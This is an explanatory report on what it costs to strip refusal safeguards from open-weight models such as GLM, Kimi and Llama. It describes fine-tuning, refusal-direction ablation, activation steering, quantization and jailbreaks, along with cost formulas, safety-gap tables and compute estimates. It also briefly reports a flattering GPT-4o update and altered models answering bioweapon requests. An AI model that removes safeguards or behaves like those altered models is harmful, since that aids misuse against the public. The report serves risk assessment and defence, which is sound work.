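# What it costs to remove the safeguards of open-weight AI models

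## Open-weight models and the ways their safeguards fail

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. Examples include Meta's Llama models and the GLM models of the Chinese company Zhipu AI (known abroad as Z.ai). A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and people can use it only through a chat page or a programming interface. According to CTC at West Point, a terrorism research centre at the US Military Academy, the developer of a closed model can update, restrict or withdraw it and can see who uses it for what, whereas nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release.

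Developers of both kinds usually add safeguards, which are any measures meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests, such as a request for help breaking into a computer network. With an open-weight model, the person the safeguards are supposed to stop may have a complete copy and can work on it in private for as long as they like. Someone determined enough can nearly always remove the safeguards, though the effort required varies.

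That effort matters more as the models improve. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, a June 2026 model, on hacking tasks and found it 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models. The institute had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that Zhipu's next model can build complete, working cyberattacks on its own, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu and sells access to a closed model, Claude. They also report that the same techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models, but Anthropic runs Claude on machines it controls and can add protections outside the model, so this compares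 the two products more than their weights.

### Why developers publish weights, and why they cannot take them back

Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A published model gives people without that money something to study and build on, and some kinds of study are impossible without the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model whose release let outside researchers do safety work on a system close to the frontier. Most public knowledge about how refusal works inside a model comes from research on open weights.

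Privacy is another reason. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers doesn't have to send patients' records to a third party. Developers also retrain published models for languages that the big companies serve badly, or for narrow jobs such as drafting legal documents. Casper and colleagues count the decentralisation of power among the benefits, and even Fasano and colleagues, who are critical of Zhipu's release, grant that a model good at hacking can help defenders secure their own systems. But these uses require the same control over the model as removing its safeguards does, since a developer who can teach a model Icelandic can also teach it to stop refusing requests.

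A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up the ability to withdraw the model, as a comparison by Casper and colleagues illustrates. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the closed model then behind ChatGPT. Outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version. OpenAI could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month from the hosting site Hugging Face when Casper and colleagues wrote. A hosting site can delete its own copy of a model, which deters casual users, but copies already downloaded still work and their owners can share them.

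A developer can publish a corrected version of an open-weight model, but users can ignore it and keep the old one. The safeguard in the old version therefore remains exposed, unchanged, to every removal method invented after its release. The developer will often not learn that the safeguard has failed, because nobody monitors use centrally and an altered model may pass between several people in several countries before it causes harm.

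### What is in the file, and what is not

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that combines them with a text. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, belongs to what Moonshot calls the 3-trillion-parameter class, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

When someone types a request, the program splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers, often several thousand long. The lists then pass through a series of layers. Each layer uses its weights to compute an adjustment to each list and adds it. After the last layer, the program converts the result into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The intermediate lists are the model's activations.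 The program computes new activations for each request, so a change to them has to be made again every time, whereas a change to the weights carries over to every later request.

Developers set the weights in stages. Pretraining comes first and takes by far the most computing. The model processes trillions of tokens of text, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to better predict what comes next. The model learns languages, facts and programming this way, as well as dangerous knowledge if the text contains it. After pretraining alone, a model will continue a text about nerve agents as readily as a recipe. Refusal training comes later and is much smaller. Developers train the model on examples of harmful requests paired with polite refusals, or reward it for declining, until it also declines similar requests that were not in its training data.

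Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining, and this knowledge is hard to remove afterward. Refusal training, which comes later, mostly leaves the knowledge in place and changes how the model responds to requests that call for it.

Companies that host a model can add protections outside it. They can use a separate program to screen requests and answers, check who their customers are, watch for patterns of misuse and close accounts. These measures provide much of the protection on a hosted service, but they do nothing against a person who runs the weights alone, because the filter is separate software that the person can choose not to start. Only safeguards in the weights themselves are part of the file. Casper and colleagues think filters are well worth publishing alongside a model for users who want them, but call them trivial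 to disable. Zhipu's protections on its own service also disappear when someone runs GLM on their own hardware, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

### Refusing and not knowing

A model may fail to help with a dangerous request because it was trained to refuse or because it never learned the relevant information. These cases can look alike from the outside, particularly if a model that lacks the information was also trained to refuse, since its refusals hide what is missing. Once an attacker removes the refusals, a model that learned the information gives a competent answer, while one that didn't gives a vague or wrong one. To get a better answer from the second model, the attacker has to supply the missing information, which is a different task from removing refusals.

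*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between refusal-based and ignorance-based safeguards. Its tests cover the refusal-based kind, as does most research on removing safeguards.

Confusing a model's willingness with its ability leads to bad measurements. SaferAI, a non-profit organisation, gave several models tasks in offensive hacking and in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. According to The Next Web, GLM-5.2 refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not complete the hacking test on it. Those refusals are good evidence about Claude's willingness but almost none about its ability, which other tests found to be a few months ahead of GLM's. That ability is what would matter if Claude's weights ever leaked.

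Researchers often score an altered model by its compliance rate, the share of harmful test requests that it answers instead of refusing, but this can overstate how dangerous the model is. Hossain and colleagues found that some heavily altered models scored as very harmful on such a measure after losing so much general ability that their answers might be of little practical use. They therefore count an attack as successful only if the model also keeps most of its earlier abilities. Any claim that someone has "removed the safeguards" of a model needs to include both its compliance rate and how much capability it retained.

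A model can lack some or all knowledge of a subject, and developers have begun to leave knowledge out on purpose. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that Moonshot cut hacking data before it released the model's weights. This lowered the model's offensive ability but left it with some knowledge of computer security, which a company that sells a programming assistant would want. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether leaving out data can limit a harmful skill that is closely tied to a useful one, as attacking computers is to defending them.

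### Five ways past a refusal

Each method below changes the weights, the activations, the numerical precision or only the input. All of them act mainly on refusal. None gives a model new knowledge, with the partial exception of fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples. It changes the weights, so the effect lasts, and anyone who does it can save and share the altered model. It can remove refusals because refusal training was itself a modest amount of training added after pretraining, and more training can overwrite it. Casper and colleagues argue that with enough data and training anyone can undo the safeguards of any model, so defenders can only aim to make the work burdensome. Hossain and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on harmless material weakened refusal as a side effect, so a company that adapts a model for customer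 service may end up with a less guarded model than it downloaded. Fine-tuning can also teach a model new material, so it is the only method on the list that can also work against ignorance-based safeguards.

Refusal-direction ablation, also called abliteration, suppresses a direction in a model's activations that strongly influences whether the model refuses. It requires no retraining, and the change can be saved in the model file so that every copy of the file includes it. The method is based on *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which found that one direction largely governs refusal in 13 openly available chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Abliterated copies of popular models now circulate publicly, and CTC at West Point describes an almost complete absence of guardrails in those included in a counter-terrorism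 benchmark.

A safeguard that depends mostly on a single direction in a model's activations should be easy to remove without damaging the model's other abilities. A chart with two axes shows why. Each request is a dot, placed according to the activations it produces. Its horizontal position depends on what the request is about, with cookery on one side and chemistry on the other, and its height depends on how strongly the model tends towards refusing. The model refuses every request above a certain horizontal line, so a change that keeps every dot below that line stops the refusals. Because this change moves no dot sideways, the model still separates chemistry from cookery as well as before and can answer questions about both. If the border between refusing and answering wound among the dots instead, no one simple change could disable the safeguard, and a cruder change would push dots sideways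 and damage the model's grasp of its subjects.

Real activations have thousands of axes, and later work suggests that refusal involves more than one direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that refusal in the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models occupies cones of up to five dimensions. A cone is a family of directions in which any mixture of the basic ones, in non-negative amounts, also strengthens refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues compared 11 sets of requests that a model might decline for different reasons, including danger, missing information and tasks beyond its abilities. Each set had its own direction. The cosine similarity between two of these directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles, was typically 0.4 to 0.6, or an angle of roughly 60 degrees.

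This protects the safeguards less than one might hope. When Joad and colleagues suppressed the direction tied to safety, the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete or impossible to fulfil, but refusals on safety grounds collapsed. In the refusals that remained, the models mostly asked for clarification or admitted a limitation, which does not prevent misuse. A single direction is too simple an account of refusal in general, but it remains a fair guide to how easily the refusals meant to prevent harm can be removed.

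Activation steering changes a model's activations while it runs but leaves its weights unchanged, so the original model returns when the steering stops. It requires access to the model's internal computation, which anyone running open weights has but the user of a chat page does not. Like ablation, it can work because pushing the activations along a few directions strongly affects whether the model refuses. But steering is adjustable and can push either way, so researchers also use it to make models refuse more. Joad and colleagues tried this with all 11 of their directions and got nearly the same result each time. As they increased the strength, the models declined more harmful requests along with more harmless ones, until they declined almost everything. The choice of direction affected how the models refused (by stating a policy, say, or asking for more context) much more than how often.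 Joad and colleagues compare steering to a single control knob. It is too coarse for a defender who wants to make a model more cautious about dangerous requests alone.

Quantization differs from the other methods because people seldom use it with safeguards in mind. It stores the weights at lower numerical precision so that the model needs less memory. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 35 at 4 bits, which can decide whether it fits on hardware that a small firm or a hobbyist owns. Storing the weights this way requires rounding them, since a 4-bit number can take only 16 different values. The user saves and runs the rounded weights, so the change lasts in that copy. Rounding could affect refusal because refusal training may have shifted many weights only slightly from their pretrained values, and rounding errors of a similar size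 can obscure those shifts. But rounding is applied regardless of what each weight contributes, so it may weaken refusal, reduce the model's abilities, or do neither noticeably. Plain quantization is therefore more of a hazard for careful users than a tool for an attacker.

A prompt attack, or jailbreak, puts a request in a form that gets past refusal. It doesn't change the model, so it has no effect on the next conversation. Closed models are vulnerable too. Prompt attacks can work because refusal training relies on examples, which can't cover every way of putting a request. *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, summarises work by Zhao and colleagues from 2025 that found separate internal signals for the harmfulness of a request and for refusing it. Under a successful prompt attack, the first signal can remain while the second fails, so the model answers a request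 that it has in some sense registered as harmful.

Developers have made their models more resistant to prompt attacks, but not enough to rely on refusal alone. According to the November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), skilled attackers given 10 attempts still got past safeguards about half of the time. A company that hosts its model can notice repeated suspicious attempts, close the account and train the next version to resist the attack. Someone who runs the weights at home has no account that can be closed, so they can try as often as their hardware allows, and a prompt that works on their copy stays useful for as long as they keep it.

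## What "cost" means when safeguards are removed

An attacker who can try as often as their hardware allows will usually get an answer eventually, so asking whether a removal method works at all is rarely informative. Methods differ in how much the attacker has to spend for each useful answer. Security engineers have thought about protection this way for decades. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) described the "work factor", the cost of getting round a protection, which a designer should compare with the resources of the likely attacker. Its example was a four-letter password, which has 456,976 possibilities. That is enough to defeat a person typing guesses at a terminal, but a computer that tries a million a second gets through them all in less than half a second.

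### The price of one useful answer

Fine-tuning has an upfront cost but costs very little per request afterwards. A prompt attack may need no preparation but fail most of the time. To compare them, let F be the one-time cost of a method, including hardware, rented computing and the attacker's working time. Let v be the cost of sending one request and getting a reply, and N the number of requests sent. The total cost is F + vN.

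Two more numbers describe what the attacker gets for the money. One is the compliance rate, p. The other, q, is the share of compliant answers that are useful, meaning correct and detailed enough to act on. It depends on what the model knew to begin with and on how much of its ability survived the removal. Out of N requests, the attacker can expect N × p answers and N × p × q useful ones. Dividing the bill by the number of useful answers gives:

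cost per useful answer = (F/N + v) / (p × q)

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) applies the same reasoning to ordinary work with language models. It divides the cost of one attempt by its probability of success, because a model that succeeds one time in ten needs ten attempts on average. If the probability is zero, the cost is infinite, which is the right result for a model that never learned the material.

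In a made-up example, method A alters the weights. It costs $300 to set up and $0.01 per request, and p and q are both 0.9. Method B is a prompt attack that costs nothing to set up and $0.01 per request, but p is 0.2 and q is 0.5.

| Requests sent (N) | Method A, cost per useful answer | Method B, cost per useful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $370 | $0.10 |
| 100 | $3.72 | $0.10 |
| 1,000 | $0.38 | $0.10 |
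| 10,000 | $0.05 | $0.10 |
| 100,000 | $0.02 | $0.10 |

B's cost per useful answer stays the same however many requests are sent, because B has no set-up cost. A's falls as N grows and meets B's when (300/N + 0.01)/0.81 equals 0.10, at about 4,200 requests. At that point A has produced about 3,400 useful answers, which would take B about 34,000 requests. B is thousands of times cheaper for a person with a single question, but A soon becomes cheaper for someone who runs a program that sends requests all day. A price for removing safeguards therefore means little unless it comes with a number of requests.

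F is a one-time cost only because nobody can repair or withdraw the attacker's copy of the model. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that hosts its own model, bans suspicious accounts and updates the model every 24 hours to block newly found prompt attacks. An attacker on that service would have to pay something like F again after every successful repair.

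Clymer and colleagues measure cost in hours. Hired testers try to get the model to answer a fixed set of harmful requests, and the developer plots the number answered against the time spent. The developer also grades each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the same model without safeguards. Few real answers are either fully useful or useless, so it makes sense to read q as an average of such grades. The developer then compares the hours with an estimate of how long would-be attackers are prepared to spend. A 40-hour barrier would stop attackers who give up after a weekend but not those who have set aside a year.

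### Failures that repeat, and answers that nobody checks

The formula treats every try as independent, but real failures cluster. If q is 0.5, each answer may have an even chance of being good, in which case asking again helps. Or the model may give good answers on half of the subject and never on the other half, in which case asking again about the second half costs money without ever producing a good answer. The formula gives the same cost for both models because their averages are the same. Readers can tell them apart if researchers publish results for each request as well as the overall rate.

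Prompt attacks have a similar problem. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) accounts for it when estimating the cost of finding a reliable prompt attack against closed models. Ten successful prompts that are all variations on one idea count for little more than one, because someone searching at random has only one target to hit.

Their estimates also include the cost of confirming that a prompt works reliably, since one success may be due to chance. They calculate that an attacker has to test a prompt about 100 times to be statistically confident that it works on at least 75% of requests in a subject. For the two models that failed their tests, they estimate that testing every candidate this thoroughly typically costs six to eight times as much as discarding the poor ones early. For a prompt attack, this searching and testing belongs in F. Method B's set-up cost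 of zero therefore applies only to an attacker who copies a prompt that someone else has already found and tested.

A more doubtful assumption is that the attacker can recognize a good answer. Refusals are obvious, but someone has to check the answers. The attacker checks N × p answers to find N × p × q useful ones, so if each check costs c, checking adds c/q to the cost of each useful answer. If a check takes ten minutes of a person's time, worth $5, this adds $5.56 per useful answer for method A and $10 for method B, compared with a few cents for computing. A now overtakes B at about 82 requests instead of 4,200. The added cost doesn't depend on the compliance rate, so where checking is expensive, an attacker should care mostly about q, and so should anyone assessing how dangerous an altered model is.

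A novice may be unable to check an answer, however much they spend. Even trained people do it badly. In *Do as AI say*, a 2021 experiment, physicians looked at chest X-rays along with diagnostic advice, some of it wrong. They made significantly worse diagnoses when the advice was wrong, whether it seemed to come from a person or an AI system.

Errors also compound in a task with many steps. If a task needs ten correct answers and the attacker acts on each without checking, a model with q = 0.9 gets them all right about 35% of the time, and a model with q = 0.5 about 0.1% of the time. A defence could exploit this by making an altered model give plausible but false answers, which would raise the cost of checking but not the cost of removal.

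Two studies of novices from February 2026 had different results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in a physical laboratory, in which access to AI models made no significant difference to whether novices completed a core set of tasks. Between the second and the eighth week, participants with access lost confidence in the models' helpfulness, while those without access gained confidence in it. One explanation in the paper, which the study did not test directly, is that experts can spot wrong answers and ask precise questions, and novices can't. Another is that four hours of training in using the models may have been too little.

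*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate, and they beat experts on three of the four sets for which expert scores existed. But the models alone often scored higher than the novices using them. On those sets, a novice who simply copied the model's answers would have outscored the typical participant who worked with it.

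A novice doesn't need to check a model's answers when they are nearly always right, and q has been rising as models improve. The difficulty of checking also depends on the task. An attacker can test code in seconds by running it, whereas a laboratory procedure may take weeks and a supply of materials before it visibly fails. The difficulty of checking therefore probably protects the public much better against novices in a laboratory than against novices writing code.

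### When one person pays and many reuse the result

For a person who downloads a model that someone else has already altered, F is only the effort of downloading it. Method A then costs 1.2 cents per useful answer from the first request, compared with 10 cents for method B, so it no longer takes 4,200 requests for method A to break even.

If a developer makes its model a hundred times more expensive to alter, F rises from $300 to $30,000. An attacker who works alone then needs more than 400,000 requests before method A beats method B, and most will not bother. But nothing changes for people who download an altered copy, as long as one person has paid the $30,000 and published the result. That person need not intend any harm. A hobbyist might do it for the challenge, or a company that sells an unrestricted chatbot might do it for profit. A higher F therefore protects the public from shared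 copies only if it deters the most willing publisher in the world, which is much harder than deterring a typical attacker.

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models with their safeguards removed on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. Users had repackaged them 8,164 times, or 2.4 times each on average, in compressed formats that run on ordinary computers. At least 1,055 accounts published originals and at least 1,011 published repackaged copies, but only 24% of the accounts that published originals did both. The people who bear the cost of removal are therefore mostly different from the people who spread the results.

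10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended such models, and classified a quarter of them as explicitly malicious. New applications appeared at a rate of about 30 a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. The increase began before the sharpest rise in the supply of altered models and coincided with easier ways of installing them. The inconvenience of installing a model is also a cost, and for someone who downloads an altered model it may be most of what remains of F.

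These counts are rough. A single AI model sorted the search results, no person checked its work, and 10a Labs did not measure its error rate. The same weights can appear in several places, which inflates the totals, and private copies are not counted. The number of applications also doesn't show how many people used them or for what.

Unlike F, the cost of checking answers is hard to share. Users can tell each other which altered models still give sensible replies, but a person with an unusual question has to judge the answer alone.

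### The cheapest method that works

*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) gives a simple way to combine the costs of different attacks. An attack tree is a diagram with the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it branching out below. The cost of the goal is the cost of the cheapest branch if any one branch is enough, or the sum of all the branches if the attacker needs every one.

Schneier gives the example of a safe. The cheapest way to open it without special equipment is to bribe the person who knows the combination, for $20,000. If the owner paid this person enough to raise the necessary bribe to $80,000, the attacker could use threats instead, for $60,000. The cheapest attack would then cost $60,000 rather than $80,000, so paying the person more to raise the bribe above $60,000 adds no security.

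In an attack tree for an open-weight model, the alternatives include fine-tuning, refusal-direction ablation, activation steering, prompt attacks, downloading a copy that someone else has altered, and switching to another model. Every branch also requires checking the answers. Averaging the cost over the branches would be misleading, because an attacker can choose the cheapest one. Suppose that three methods cost $50, $400 and $1,000 for the same result. If a new defence raises the cost of the most expensive method to $100,000, the average rises from $483 to more than $33,000, but the attacker still pays $50. If the developer blocks the $50 method instead, the average cost of the remaining two is only $700, but the attacker now pays $400, eight times as much as before.

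The cheapest method must be one the attacker can use. Someone who can't write code or lacks suitable hardware can use fewer branches than a well-funded group. As Schneier puts it, the attacker's characteristics determine which parts of the tree matter. The number of requests also matters, since method B is cheapest for one request and method A for ten thousand.

Attackers can also hire a human expert instead of using AI. Erol and colleagues take the lowest cost across every available model and a hired human expert, and measure a new model's value by how much it lowers that cost. Applied to misuse, this measures marginal uplift in money. The lowest cost can fall with each new open-weight release, but the size of the drop depends on what was already available. If an older altered model already answers a question well for 2 cents, a new one that does so for 1 cent adds almost nothing, whereas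 the first model to answer a hard question can lower the cost from an expert's fee to a few cents.

Nobody knows the true minimum cost, however. Testers can estimate the cost only of methods they have thought of, and the cheapest of these sets an upper limit on what an attacker needs to spend. Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out in 1975 that attackers can defeat many protections indirectly, such as by searching for a design mistake, and that it is very hard to estimate how long such a search will take. Refusal training is one such protection. A 2023 estimate that considered only fine-tuning would have missed refusal-direction ablation.

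A test in which every attack fails can still give a minimum cost. As a rule of thumb, if n randomly chosen attempts all fail, one can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 3/n, or 0.3% after 1,000 failures. Timm and colleagues use this rule for the two closed models that withstood all their prompt attacks, and report a cost of "more than" a certain sum instead of the infinite cost that simple division would give. This minimum applies only to the kind of attack they tested. They left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, and one of those might be cheaper.

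### The safety gap

The cost of removing safeguards has to be compared with what the attacker gains. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), from the non-profit research organisation FAR.AI, proposes a measure of this gain and provides software to calculate it. The paper defines a model's effective dangerous capability as its ability to give accurate, usable help with harmful requests. The safety gap is the difference in this capability before and after someone removes the safeguards.

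Ideally, testers would put realistic dangerous questions to a model and have experts mark the answers. Dombrowski and colleagues know of no such test, and publishing one could itself be dangerous. They therefore measure two things separately and multiply them:

effective dangerous capability ≈ accuracy × compliance rate

The accuracy comes from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions are harmless but test knowledge related to dangerous work. The software compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the options A, B, C and D and counts the most probable one as the model's answer, so refusing can't lower the score. The compliance rate comes from 1,111 open-ended harmful requests in the same three fields, and another AI model judges whether each reply complied. The software then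 removes the safeguards, by fine-tuning or by refusal-direction ablation, and repeats both measurements. It also tests the altered model on trivia questions to check whether ordinary replies have become worse.

Dombrowski and colleagues applied this to Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The table gives the biology results for fine-tuning on harmful examples. The last three columns are calculated from their published accuracies and compliance rates.

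| Parameters | Accuracy after removal | Compliance before | Compliance after | Capability before | Capability after | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 3 billion | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 8 billion | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 70 billion (Llama 3.3) | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| 405 billion | 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

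Removal left accuracy almost unchanged at every size. Larger models knew more, so removing their safeguards released more.

Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the safety gap widens with model size. It does overall, but it dips at 70 billion parameters because that model already complied with 18% of the harmful requests before anyone altered it. Capability after removal rises with each increase in size. In a second family, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, the biology gap after ablation grew from about 0.10 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model to about 0.65 for the 72-billion-parameter one. More than half of that growth came from better refusals in the larger original model, and the rest from greater capability after removal. A developer could narrow its model's safety gap by training it to refuse less. Capability after removal is therefore the more useful number for deciding whether to release a model.

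Accuracy × compliance is a rough estimate of p × q in the cost formula. It leaves out F and v, so the gap measures how much an attacker gains by removing the safeguards but not how much the removal costs. The estimate is probably too high for weak models in particular. With four options per question, a model that knows nothing scores 0.25 by guessing, and if it complied with every request, its "dangerous capability" would also be 0.25. Choosing the right option is also easier than writing a correct explanation. Fine-tuning made the Llama models' replies to trivia questions worse without lowering their multiple-choice scores, so the true q after fine-tuning may be lower than the accuracy suggests. Dombrowski and colleagues call the product a proxy and note that they studied only two model families, neither of which had safeguards designed to resist alteration.

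In the "capability before" column, every Llama from the smallest to the largest scores 0.03 or lower, except the 70-billion-parameter model. A company that tested only the versions it meant to release would have seen almost no increase in danger, while the capability after removal doubled. Dombrowski and colleagues looked through the public documents of Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek in 2025 and found no sign that any of the three had tested its models with the safeguards removed.

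## Computing, money and skill

A developer could test its own model with the safeguards removed at little expense, because altering a finished model takes a tiny fraction of the computing used to train it. An attacker benefits from the same difference. Two rules of thumb show how large the difference is.

### Counting the operations

To process a token, a language model multiplies each weight by an activation and adds the result to a running total. That makes two arithmetic operations per parameter, so a forward pass (one pass through all the layers) takes about 2 × parameters operations per token. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to change each weight to improve the prediction. At each layer, it calculates how the error depends on the layer's weights and how it depends on the layer's input. The second result is used in the calculations for the previous layer. Each of these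 two calculations takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so training takes about 6 × parameters operations per token in total.

For a model with 70 billion parameters, fine-tuning on one million tokens (several long novels' worth of text) comes to

6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^6 = 4.2 × 10^17 operations.

Pretraining the same model on 15 trillion tokens, about as many as Meta used for Llama 3, comes to

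6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations.

Pretraining therefore takes 15 million times as much computing. The number of parameters cancels out, so the ratio would be the same for a model ten times the size.

Suppose a rented graphics processor, the type of chip that does most AI computing, performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice and costs $3 an hour. It would finish the fine-tuning in about 18 minutes, for less than a dollar. The pretraining would take it 500 years and cost about $13 million, excluding staff, data and failed experiments.

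The table places all five methods on this scale for the same model. The amounts of text are round numbers chosen for the comparison.

| Method | Assumed work | Operations | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Training on 1 million tokens | 4.2 × 10^17 | 1 in 15 million |
| Refusal-direction ablation | Forward passes over 100,000 tokens, then one edit of the weights | 1.4 × 10^16 | 1 in 450 million |
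| Activation steering | Forward passes over 100,000 tokens | 1.4 × 10^16 | 1 in 450 million |
| Prompt attack | One attempt of 1,000 tokens | 1.4 × 10^14 | 1 in 45 billion |
| Quantization | Rounding every weight once, at 5 operations each | 3.5 × 10^11 | 1 in 18 trillion |

Ablation and steering need no backward pass. Nearly all of their computing goes into finding the refusal direction, and the edit that follows in ablation takes very little by comparison. Steering repeats its change for every token, but this adds at most a few hundred thousand operations to the 140 billion each token already takes. A prompt attack takes little computing per attempt, and about 3,000 attempts use as much as the fine-tuning.

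These figures can vary a good deal in practice. Software that tries 100 versions of an ablation and tests each on 100,000 tokens would use more than three times as much computing as the fine-tuning in the table, but this would still cost only about $3 at the assumed price. The computing for all five methods costs so little that an attacker has little reason to choose between them on that basis. The low cost also makes defence harder. If a defence forced an attacker to fine-tune on a thousand times as much text, the computing would cost roughly $900, which is still 1/15,000 of the cost of pretraining.

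### Altering a large model and running it

The operation counts leave out memory, which for a large model costs more than the arithmetic. A computer has to hold all the weights to alter or run a model. Ordinary fine-tuning needs several times that much memory, because the program keeps extra numbers for every weight it adjusts. At 16 bytes per parameter, a common figure, fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 1.1 terabytes, compared with 140 gigabytes for the weights alone. Low-rank adaptation, a popular form of fine-tuning, avoids most of this extra memory by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a much smaller set of added ones. If the original weights are also quantized, one graphics processor can be enough.

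Many of the largest open-weight models have a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only some of the weights for each token. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has a trillion weights but uses about 32 billion at a time, so it needs less than half as many operations per token as a model that uses all of its 70 billion weights. But Kimi K2 may use any of the trillion for the next token, so the computer has to keep them all in memory. That takes about 500 gigabytes even at 4 bits per weight, which makes the hardware expensive.

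Its successor, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Callahan (2026), in *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops ‘Without Pushback.’*, puts the download at about 1.56 terabytes, which works out to a little over 4 bits per weight. Downloading it over a 100-megabit internet connection would take a day and a half. Holding it in memory takes at least 20 graphics processors with 80 gigabytes each, which cost $60 an hour in total at the price assumed above. Altering the model requires those processors for hours or days, and running it around the clock costs about $44,000 a month.

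A model's size therefore does more to stop people from running it at home than from altering it. Once one well-equipped person has altered the model and shared it, everyone else only needs hardware that can run it, as they would for the original.

Hosting companies solve that problem by sharing the hardware among many customers, which makes each request cheap. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives prices for a simulated attack on a company network, in which each model could use up to 100 million tokens. A full run cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at their developers' advertised prices, and about $85 with either Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, two older closed models. Shorter tasks that GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 both always solved cost $6.12 each with GLM-5.2 and $15.17 with Opus 4.6. But an attacker can't buy an altered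 model from the original developer at these rates, and someone who rents processors for private use pays for them even when they are idle.

One serious attempt at a long cyberattack, like those in the institute's runs, can easily use more computing than removing the safeguards did. Passing 100 million tokens through a 70-billion-parameter model takes 1.4 × 10^19 operations, 33 times as many as the fine-tuning in the table. The true multiple is lower, because the model has already processed much of the text in a long task and the software can reuse stored results.

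### Published prices and times

In October 2023 researchers reported that they had cut the refusal rate of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model to about 1%, using low-rank adaptation on one graphics processor with a budget of less than $200. That month another group weakened the refusals of a hosted commercial model for a few dollars through its developer's fine-tuning service. By 2024 the time needed to remove the safeguards of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model had fallen to about half an hour on one processor. These studies are useful mainly as history because the models are now far behind the best, but they show that a student could already afford to remove safeguards when open-weight chat models were new.

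Reports from 2026 give times more often than prices. *Researchers Strip AI Guardrails From Google, Meta Models in Minutes* (Curry, 2026) reports that in May researchers used purpose-built software to get past the safeguards of Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3.3, and that the altered models then answered requests about biological weapons. *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month* (Mills, 2026) reports a test in which removal took less than 10 minutes. These times fit the operation counts, but they include only the software's running time, not the time spent beforehand choosing a model, obtaining hardware and getting everything working.

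Removing the safeguards of GLM-5.3, a current large model, costs about $1,200, according to *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), a blog post about Anthropic's analysis of the model. This figure is second-hand, and it doesn't show that removal has become six times harder since 2023, because GLM-5.3 is a different kind of model and the two totals may not count the same things.

Estimates of the cost of removing safeguards can differ by a factor of thousands depending on what they include. Suppose a specialist rents eight graphics processors at $3 an hour each for a 40-hour week. The rental comes to $960, and the specialist's time, at $100 an hour, adds $4,000. Most of the week goes on installing software, on runs that crash or ruin the model, and on checking whether the result still gives sensible answers. The one successful run may account for only $1 of the rental. The cost of the same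 week's work could therefore appear as $1 in a paper that includes only that run, $960 in a paper that includes the whole rental, and $4,960 in the budget of a company that also includes the specialist's salary.

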